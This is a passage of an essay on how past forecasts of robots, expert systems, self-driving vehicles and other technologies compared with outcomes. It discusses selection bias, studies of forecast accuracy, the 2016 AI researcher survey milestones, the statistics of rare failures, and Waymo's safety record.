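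By the end of 1986 General Motors was cutting back. Two of its newest plants had more workers and lower productivity than many of its American competitors' older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Smith admitted that software had been a problem. The company had planned to build its next family cars on robot carriers that moved between work stations, but it went back to an ordinary assembly line.

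General Motors' most productive American plant was a relatively low-tech one in Fremont, California, which it owned and ran with Toyota and which Tesla later bought. The plant did better than the company's other factories with less automation, which suggests that General Motors had misjudged what was making them inefficient. This comparison is more telling than the one in the Tuck case study, which reports that General Motors made 11.7 cars per employee in 1986 and Toyota made 57.7. General Motors made over two thirds of its own parts, so many of its employees were doing work that Toyota left to suppliers.

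The robot itself was also less than half the cost of an installation in one example. Hunt and Hunt reproduce a costing by Tanner and Adolfson in which a machine-loading robot accounts for $55,000 of a $125,000 installation. The rest includes conveyors, design work, training and lost production while staff get the system running. General Motors could buy robots faster than its staff could learn to use them. At its Hamtramck plant, simply removing the unproved equipment improved efficiency. The plant manager credited the plant's later progress mostly to the employees, who cut faults per car by 73% between 1986 and 1991.

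### Late success in a few jobs

Robots did well where engineers could arrange the work to suit them. One example is spot welding, which joins sheets of metal at fixed points. A car factory makes only a few types of body, the line can put each one in exactly the right place, and the job never changes, so it hardly matters that the robot can't see. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* found that carmakers still used robots mainly for welding, painting and moving materials at the end of the 1980s. General Motors had expected assembly to be the largest use, but it was not among the main ones.

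The number of robots in the United States did eventually reach the forecast levels. The trade association counted 53,000 by January 1995, according to WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995), and 158,000 around the end of 2005, according to Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*. Hunt and Hunt's minimum of 50,000 was therefore reached about four years late, a slip ratio of about 1.6, and the 150,000 attributed to the Delphi survey about fifteen years late, a ratio of about 2.9. By 2024 China alone had more than two million industrial robots, according to JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*.

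Immature technology does not explain the whole delay. In 1991 Japan, with about half America's population, had 176,000 robots, more than any of these forecasters had expected in America. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since Japan's robot association had long counted simpler machines as robots. But Japan still used far more robots than America, so the machines of the time were good enough for many more American factories than used them.

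The Commerce Department's explanation is that Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers, while American manufacturers could hire people for less than a robot cost. The Chicago Fed partly blamed American robot makers for building complicated, expensive machines that imitated human abilities when simpler ones would have sold. The makers replied that their customers were too cautious. The technology succeeded too late for most of these companies. The value of American-made shipments fell by a third between 1984 and 1989 while imports doubled, and several large firms left the business.

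The broadest predictions have done worse. Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University thought robots could conceivably replace almost all operators in American manufacturing by 2025, though they were careful not to call it likely. Many people still operate machines in American factories.

### How an expert system reaches a decision

Unlike robots, expert systems were purely software. Programmers interviewed a specialist and wrote down what they learned as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". A program called the inference engine then worked out which rules applied to each case.

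Suppose a program checks orders for computers, and it has three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the order has a controller and the cabinet has no room for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order has a second cabinet and no power supply for it, add a power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but forgets the controller, and the cabinet is already full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. Rule 2 then applies, so the program adds a cabinet, and rule 3 leads it to add a power supply. Then no rule applies and the program stops. It can also print the rules it used, so a technician can check how it reached the result.

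In 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, began using a much bigger program of this kind, which it called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it. Customers ordered Digital's computers as long lists of parts, which often left something out or included parts that didn't fit together. XCON corrected the lists. Published estimates of the company's savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year, so expert systems were not simply a fad.

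But the savings came with a growing amount of maintenance. XCON started with fewer than a thousand rules. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to a paper by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen. They wrote that XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change.

The small example shows why. If the company brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 still adds a separate controller that nobody needs, and rules 2 and 3 may then add a cabinet and a power supply for it. Somebody has to correct rule 1 and check every rule that depends on it. This takes a minute with three rules, but a system with thousands needs a permanent team of specialists. Digital could justify the expense because it sold expensive machines made from a known list of parts, but few companies had a problem as valuable and as well defined.

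### Brittleness and the difficulty of asking experts

In 1984, the computer scientist John McCarthy described a worse kind of failure. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections, had done well in tests against doctors. McCarthy pointed out that, given a diagnosis of cholera, it would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration first. A doctor would know to replace the lost fluids, but MYCIN had no rule for doing so.

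Researchers call expert systems brittle because they work well on the cases their rules cover but can fail badly, and without warning, on cases just beyond them. They have only their rules, so they can't fall back on common sense in an unfamiliar case as a person can.

Adding more rules was the obvious remedy, but it was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, called extracting knowledge from experts a bottleneck. Experts often cannot state the rules they follow. They tend to give a tidy version first and remember the exceptions only when the program gets a case wrong. Each exception needs its own rule, and there are always more exceptions, so expert systems face a long tail of unusual cases even though they do no physical work.

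Expert systems did not have to act in the physical world, but they still spread much less widely than their supporters expected. This matters for robots because it shows that the difficulty of physical action can't be the whole reason for delay.

### The market for Lisp machines

Programmers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented in the late 1950s. Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed for it. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to fit a Lisp processor on a single chip, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

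The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies like Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and they cost much less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

This collapse is weak evidence that expert systems had failed, though people often cite it as proof. Even satisfied customers would have stopped buying special hardware once a cheaper computer could run their expert systems. The collapse is better evidence about forecasts of company revenue, since a technology can keep improving while the firms that sell it fail. The American robot makers had a similar experience.

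### The Fifth Generation project and the Pilot's Associate

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. The ministry wanted a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge by running many processors at once. People would be able to talk to it in ordinary language, and it would translate documents and interpret pictures.

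The researchers built parallel computers that ran logic programs at roughly the bottom of the range of speeds they had aimed for, a target they could measure. They made little progress on the human abilities that had made the project famous, and they did not produce a machine that people could talk to or one that companies wanted to buy. By the time the project ended in 1992, after spending about $400 million, the ministry was offering its software free to anyone.

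America responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the initiative. To win money from Congress, the initiative's managers promised three military applications. One was the Pilot's Associate, a set of five expert systems that would advise a fighter pilot on matters such as tactics and aircraft faults.

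In a demonstration in March 1988, the Pilot's Associate found a stuck fuel valve and drew up a new mission plan, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of processing. The managers weren't worried because they expected faster computers to close the gap. According to Good Science Project, they were right about the computers, and research on speech recognition was also going well. The Air Force hoped to put the system in aircraft within three years, but never did. Progress on the components was therefore a poor guide to when the whole system would be ready.

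### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Another of the three applications was a self-driving vehicle for the army, called the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The defence company Martin Marietta built it with eight wheels, a video camera and a laser scanner. The 1983 plan set target speeds and dates, and the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists them with the results.

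| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 km/h on roads from 1985 | An average of 3 km/h in 1985, and 10 km/h by 1986 |
| Up to 80 km/h on roads by 1990 | A top speed of 20 km/h in 1987 |
| Up to 5 km/h off road from 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h from August 1987, completing about 75% of runs |
| Up to 10 km/h off road by 1989 | DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988 |

The vehicle was close to schedule for most of the project, as the number of robots in use had been in 1985. But its makers were tuning it for each demonstration, and the organisers chose off-road routes with no obstacles too small for its sensors to detect. Good Science Project describes obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. Changes in light or shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. The engineers began to fear that they would need a separate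 vision program for each condition, the same kind of problem that XCON's maintainers faced.

In late 1987 a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told them that Martin Marietta was spending much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. Roland and Shiman, whom Good Science Project quotes, add that the army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and took little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

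A team at Carnegie Mellon kept working with less money and fewer deadlines. DARPA had set aside $1.2 million for its first two vehicles. The team's ALVINN system was a neural network that learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so nobody had to write rules for each kind of road. In 1991 it drove at more than 80 km/h. The team had reached the speed DARPA promised for 1990 only a year late, giving a slip ratio of 1.1. But it did so with a different vehicle and a method that most vision researchers had ignored for nearly twenty years, and the army still had no driverless vehicle it could use.

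## Does the record look worse because we remember the failures?

Self-driving cars and the robots of the 1980s are famous for being late, which makes them suspect as evidence of how often machines arrive late. Choosing past cases because they were late, a mistake called selection on the outcome, makes lateness look more common than it is.

### How a bad list distorts the count

Suppose companies announce 100 new technologies, each with a date, and 20 of them turn out late. The base rate of lateness is 20%. Years later, a journalist writing about broken promises lists the cases she can remember. If she remembers only the 20 late ones, the base rate will appear to be 100%, five times the true rate, even if she checks every date carefully.

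People rarely forget every technology that arrived on time, but forgetting most of them still makes delays look much more common than they were. If 20 of 100 technologies were late, and people remember nine in ten of the late ones and one in ten of the punctual ones, they will recall 18 late cases and 8 punctual ones. The share that were late will then appear to be 69% instead of 20%. Asking more people won't help much, because they have mostly forgotten the same technologies.

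Selection bias can also make the record look better than it is. Many technologies fail early and attract little notice, so someone who studies only the products now on sale will conclude that every technology eventually reaches the market.

The remedy is to choose cases using only what people knew when the promise was made. A forecaster could list every machine for which a company gave a public launch date between 2012 and 2017, and only then look up what happened. The Clemson team came close to this for self-driving cars, because its search of academic databases found predictions whether or not they had come true. But even a fair sample of promises about self-driving cars covers only one technology, which is notorious for being late. The predictions Brooks published in 2018 have a similar weakness. He made them before he knew the outcomes, but he mostly chose subjects on which he thought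 other people were too optimistic.

### Drones, air taxis and Hyperloop

We could easily add more late machines to the list. Three of the best known date from the same decade as the carmakers' promises. One was Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through a low-pressure tube at close to the speed of an airliner. Musk published a design in 2013 and left other companies to build it.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Slip ratio |
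|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2013: parcels by drone in four or five years | 2017 or 2018 | Deliveries to customers in California and Texas from December 2022 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Uber, 2018: paid rides in electric air taxis | 2023 | Uber sold the project in 2020; Brooks knew of none in commercial service in summer 2026 | At least 1.6, counting any company |
| Hyperloop One, 2016: passengers in its tubes | 2021 | Two employees rode along a 500-metre test track in 2020; the company closed in 2023 | Abandoned |

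All three look bad, but the drones were late only by one definition. Amazon made its first delivery in December 2016, earlier than its founder Jeff Bezos had suggested, though it was in an English trial with two customers. Two months before that, the American company Zipline had begun flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda. If another company's success counts, as it did in the generous grading of the car promises, delivery drones were a working service about three years after Bezos spoke, although people remember them as late because they think of Amazon.

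The record of air taxis is harder to defend. The German company Volocopter hoped to carry paying passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but didn't get its aviation approval in time. Brooks describes one American firm that does sell its aircraft, a single-seater that takes many days of training to fly. The firm's chief executive told him in March that it had sold six, at $4 million each. Brooks may be overlooking China, where in 2025 the regulator allowed two operators to sell short flights in a pilotless aircraft made by EHang. Those flights are still far from the city-wide network that Uber described.

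Hyperloop is the clearest failure. Brooks says the last Hyperloop company has gone out of business, and he thinks the idea never made technical sense.

### Solar power and other early arrivals

One could just as easily list technologies that beat their forecasts. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a scenario in which the world had 244 gigawatts of solar panels by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, after seven years instead of 21, which gives a slip ratio of 0.33. The agency called its figures scenarios rather than forecasts because they assumed that governments would not adopt new policies. But for most of the following decade, it kept publishing figures that were too low.

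Mobile phones are another popular example of a technology that outpaced forecasts. Around 1980, consultants reportedly told AT&T that America would have 900,000 subscribers by 2000, and it had more than 100 million. AI software has also advanced faster than most of the recent predictions about it, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of them in October 2026.

Early solar power had much in common with the three late machines. Engineers understood the basic physics, but the products were much too expensive for ordinary use. The technologies also depended on governments, to subsidise solar panels or to let drones and air taxis fly. Each had enthusiasts and well-informed critics. A forecaster who knew only these things could not have told solar power apart from the late machines.

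Two differences were visible at the time. Solar panels already had paying customers and prices that had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980, while hyperloops had no price record. The second difference is that Amazon, Uber and Hyperloop One were promoting their own plans, whereas the International Energy Agency had nothing to sell. The contrast between late and early technologies may therefore partly reflect whether founders or outsiders made the forecasts.

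Solar power is on the list because it arrived early, so it was selected for its outcome just as Hyperloop was. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about long-range forecasts choose their examples this way. People who think such forecasts are possible list a few that look prescient, and people who disagree list a few that failed badly.

### What evenly sampled forecasts show

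A few researchers have done better by taking whole collections of old forecasts and scoring every forecast they could check. The collections still have gaps, but nobody chose the forecasts in them for being late.

The best known is a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published in 1967 and considered very likely before 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant a prediction that was hard to believe anyone had made. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

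That rule is strict. A forecast failed if six judges gave it a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, for an average of 2.25. But a more lenient rule might not have changed the result much. The futurist Andy Hines judged the same list by himself and concluded that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close.

About half of the forecasts came true, but Kahn and Wiener, two leading experts, seem to have expected a far better score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they probably meant nothing weaker than this, because they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, for which they would bet at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations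 on the main list were even more likely.

Three other studies used larger or more varied samples. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts from industry, government and universities for the American defence department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, extended the work to long-range forecasts about many subjects, including population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored descriptions of warfare in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel.

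| Study | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | Arrival within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts for ten or more years ahead, 128 of them about technology | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range | 37% for technology |
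| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts of military technology | A fully tested system anywhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast is correct if the event happens within three years of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. An event that happens too early also counts as a failure, and the International Energy Agency's solar figure would have failed badly.

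Kott and Perconti's rule is the most generous of the four, which probably explains much of their high score. A technology counted if it was on sale, in experimental use, or if any country had built a working system and qualified it in tests, even if no army used it. Most of the experts thought a robot ground vehicle for scouting had met this standard. The army's lack of interest in the Autonomous Land Vehicle wouldn't have counted against it under this rule. Kott and Perconti were measuring something close to the demonstration stage, but most promises about self-driving cars concerned later stages.

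Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a technology might exist by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would. If anything, this made the forecasts look worse. But they also dropped statements too vague to check. All ten judges were senior scientists working for the US Army, which had paid for some of this technology, so they may have been lenient in judging whether it existed.

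The record does look worse to some extent because people remember the failures. By the generous marker's scoring, 4 of the carmakers' 32 promises, or about 13%, came true on time. In the broader studies, the figure for technology was between a third and a half, except for Fye and colleagues' longest forecasts and Kott and Perconti's lenient scoring. But even without the self-driving record, these studies show that most dated predictions about technology fail.

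This was also true before computers. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and technical experts did scarcely better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change, so always predicting against new machines is unlikely to make a forecaster more accurate.

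Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. When the programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists, the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions. Muehlhauser's 2019 essay raises the same problem with all the large studies. Nobody can tell whether 45% is a good score without knowing what an ordinary well-informed person would have predicted at the time.

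### Are forecasts late, or just wrong?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time a technology would need as often as they underestimated it, which seems to contradict the idea of habitual delay. Mullins reached the same conclusion about long-range forecasts. If both are right, technology forecasts don't tend to be either early or late, and slip ratios should cluster around 1.

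We can't measure how many years off a forecast was until the event happens. Mullins could measure timing for only 236 of 423 forecasts. The other 187 had no arrival date, presumably because most of the events had not happened. Leaving out these open cases removes the worst delays. Mullins also excluded 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years.

The analysis included 58 forecasts from panels of experts, and only 19 of the predicted events had happened. Those 19 came an average of six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look too cautious if the other 39 are ignored. Some of the 19 may not have been early in any useful sense, because a few forecasts described things that already existed. In 1964, for example, one panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but American soldiers had been using bazookas since 1942.

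The finding that errors are balanced therefore applies to technologies that arrive. It is no reason to expect Optimus on time, because nobody knows yet whether Optimus will arrive at all. Fye and colleagues also had a more useful result: experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and people who extrapolated from measured trends were best at predicting when. Solar power fits this well, since its price trend was a better guide than most opinions about it.

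Vague language leaves one more gap in these studies. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up to the defence study. The analysts found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess but could verify only 1,055, and nobody knows whether the rest were more or less accurate.

### Information and physical things

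Forecasters have generally done better with information technology than with other technologies. Albright divided the 100 forecasts from 1967 into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The economist John Kay looked back at the same book and thought electronics was the only area in which someone writing in 1966 would have expected too little.

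Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap in the same direction. Their 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communications scored 87% on average, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 65%. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are far from obvious. Albright suggests that the price and power of computers were already following steady trends in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend them.

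If that is right, the important distinction may be between technologies with a steady trend and those without one. Solar panels are as physical as delivery drones, but they had a steady trend. The defence study doesn't support a simple split between software and machines either. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than most others, and they couldn't explain why from their data. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that robots are always late, although defence forecasts about robots are often about components or prototypes and seldom about products for the public.

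### Does hype lead to success in the end?

People often explain disappointing technologies with the hype cycle, a story the research firm Gartner has used since the 1990s. In it, a new technology attracts attention, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to ordinary use. On this view, disappointment is almost a good sign, because recovery comes next.

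Gartner publishes a chart each year showing where it thinks dozens of technologies stand. Gartner chose the technologies in the old charts before anyone knew how they would turn out, so using those charts largely avoids selection on the outcome. However, they cover only technologies that were exciting enough to include.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle pattern in Gartner's own databases and found that the evidence did not match the firm's reports. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts the same year. His firm, ICON Ventures, wrote that two decades of predictions had held up "Not that well" in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*.

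In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that do slump, six in ten never recover. Self-driving taxis recovered after 2022, but Hyperloop did not. If a forecaster knows only that a technology is in a slump, its chance of recovering is about 40%.

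That estimate depends on which technologies Gartner chose and what The Economist counted as recovery. It also covers all kinds of technology, so it can't show whether physical machines fare worse than software.

### The same experts on laundry and mathematics

The studies so far compare forecasters who wrote in different decades about different things. A survey from May and June 2016 allows a better comparison, because one group of people predicted dates for both physical and digital milestones at the same time. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, and a random subset of at least 24 respondents estimated when each would become feasible.

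Each date is a median, the point by which the group as a whole thought a milestone was as likely as not to have happened. The milestones were chosen in 2016, so nobody could have picked them for being late. Only three of the 32 required a robot body. In a separate question about jobs, the researchers expected machines to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

The table compares these four with seven digital milestones, including the three that the researchers expected soonest. The scores in the last two columns are judgements, and they are least certain for tasks where nobody has run the survey's exact test.

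| Milestone | Median date | Position in December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots fold many garments, but apparently more slowly | Open: at least 1.9 |
| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Robots build simple designs, apparently not any set | Open: at least 1.2 |
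| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km in city streets, on two legs | Spring 2028 | Reached in effect in April 2026 | 0.8 |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Driverless freight on a few routes | Not yet due |
| **Digital** | | | |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | People still won that year's contest | Above 1 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 | 0.9 |
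| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | A program called AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, which may not include the very best | Disputed: 0.6, or at least 1.7 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Mid-2024 | Chatbots could do this for most major languages by 2023 | 0.8 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | Late 2024 | Reached by 2021 | 0.6 |
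| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | Early 2026 | Reached by 2023 | 0.7 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | 0.3 |

The footrace milestone is the surprise, because it came roughly two years early. On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half-marathon through a district of Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than any human has run the distance. At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, compared with a human track record of about 12 minutes 35 seconds. The robots had their own lane and the world's best runners weren't in the race, so someone judging the milestone strictly could wait for a direct contest, though few people would expect the humans to win.

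The forecasts for laundry and Lego erred in the opposite direction. The researchers expected the Lego sets, the Python programs and the translations at nearly the same time, about eight years ahead. Both digital tasks came early, but the Lego sets are two years overdue. The comparison is fair because the same pool of experts made all three predictions in the same few weeks, and most had no product to promote (82% worked in universities).

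We can learn more from the order of the predictions than from their dates. These researchers expected a robot to fold laundry about 28 years before a computer could match the best Putnam students, but the computer succeeded first. Faster progress in AI as a whole can't explain that, because it should have brought laundry folding forward too. The researchers expected original mathematics to take longest of all, predicting that machines would routinely find and prove theorems worthy of a top journal by about 2060. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous conjectures, although people had usually chosen the question.

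In this survey, tasks that involve handling objects fell further behind forecasts than digital tasks did, but physical tasks in general did not. A running robot repeats one movement on a road and never has to pick anything up, while a robot handling shirts or Lego bricks has to use its hands on objects that turn up in many different positions. This matters for Optimus, whose hands are still a problem.

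Three milestones are still a very small sample. If the survey's medians were perfectly judged, each milestone would have an even chance of being late, and two that were due would both be late a quarter of the time by luck. Grace and colleagues also found that people gave different dates when asked to name a year for a given probability than when asked to name a probability for a given year. The respondents were experts in machine learning, and probably few of them had built a robot hand.

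The forecast for truck drivers will be a better test, because truck driving is a whole job and the predicted dates are close. The median forecast was 10.2 years among researchers who had studied in Asia, 10.6 among those who had studied in North America and 13.2 among those who had studied in Europe. The first of these periods ended in the summer of 2026, and the last ends in 2029. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but later put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Aurora's is a paid service on a motorway route, whereas the survey asked about machines that could do everything a truck driver does for less money.

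## Why do rare situations and costly errors slow machines down?

A truck that hauls freight from Dallas to Houston with nobody in the cab can do the common part of a truck driver's job. The rest of the job includes handling a mattress in the road, a police officer waving traffic onto the shoulder, or a loading dock with a jammed gate. Each of these situations is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. Engineers call them the long tail. They seldom come up in a demonstration, but a service runs long enough to encounter them.

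### What another factor of ten buys

Suppose a warehouse robot handles every ordinary parcel but fails on 1,000 kinds of odd parcel, such as those that leak or have a label under a fold. Each kind turns up once in 100,000 parcels, so together they make up 1% of the work. Visitors who watch the robot handle 20 parcels have an 82% chance of seeing no failures, but a customer who gives it 200 parcels a day will see about two failures daily.

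| Success rate | How often one robot fails | Chance of a day with no failure | Failures a day among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Twice a day | 13% | 2,000 |
| 99.9% | Every 5 days | 82% | 200 |
| 99.99% | Every 50 days | 98% | 20 |
| 99.999% | Every 500 days | 99.8% | 2 |

A robot that completes 99% of its tasks needs somebody nearby. At 99.9%, one person can look after several robots. At 99.99%, a customer may forget that the robot ever fails, but a company with 1,000 robots, each doing 200 tasks a day, still has to deal with 20 failures a day.

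To get from 99% to 99.9%, the engineers have to find and fix 900 of the 1,000 kinds of failure. One robot encounters any particular kind about once in 500 days, so it would need more than three years to encounter 900 of them. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need just over a day. Fixing the faults would take longer, but the example shows why companies want large fleets early, and why a machine can improve slowly for years and then much faster once customers start buying it.

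### The rule of three

It also takes a long time to prove that a machine is reliable, even if it never fails during the test. Say a robot has a true failure rate of p and completes n tasks without a failure. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 perfect parcels, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. Showing that the robot succeeds 99.999% of the time takes 300,000 perfect parcels, or about four years of one robot's work.

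*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

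A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without one. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

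In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who later reworked the problem objects that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Engineers take precautions that give them some confidence before the first mile, and driving adds to it. Their final confidence depends heavily on their initial confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. The car is about eight times as likely to go a hundred million miles without a death if it is safer. After those miles, an engineer who was initially 50% sure that the car is safer should be 89% sure, but one who was initially 10% sure should be only 47% sure.

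### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars now drive more than four million miles a week, compared with about 420,000 for RAND's hypothetical fleet. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The table shows Waymo's estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from published rates and differences.

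| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, which is understandable because a car can't do much about the driver behind it.

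We can learn almost nothing about Waymo's death rate from the same three crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but the bottom row of the table includes them, so there were at most three, not counting any crash whose police report Waymo couldn't get. If all three were fatal and killed one person each, Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate in 2013. If none were fatal, the cars would still have driven slightly less than the distance needed to pass RAND's test.

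All of Waymo's figures ignore fault, and on that basis at least one death counts. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Allowing for one death raises the distance in the RAND calculation from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for these cars because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

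All these figures come from the company, though it publishes the underlying data and has put its methods through peer review. The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than people's in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

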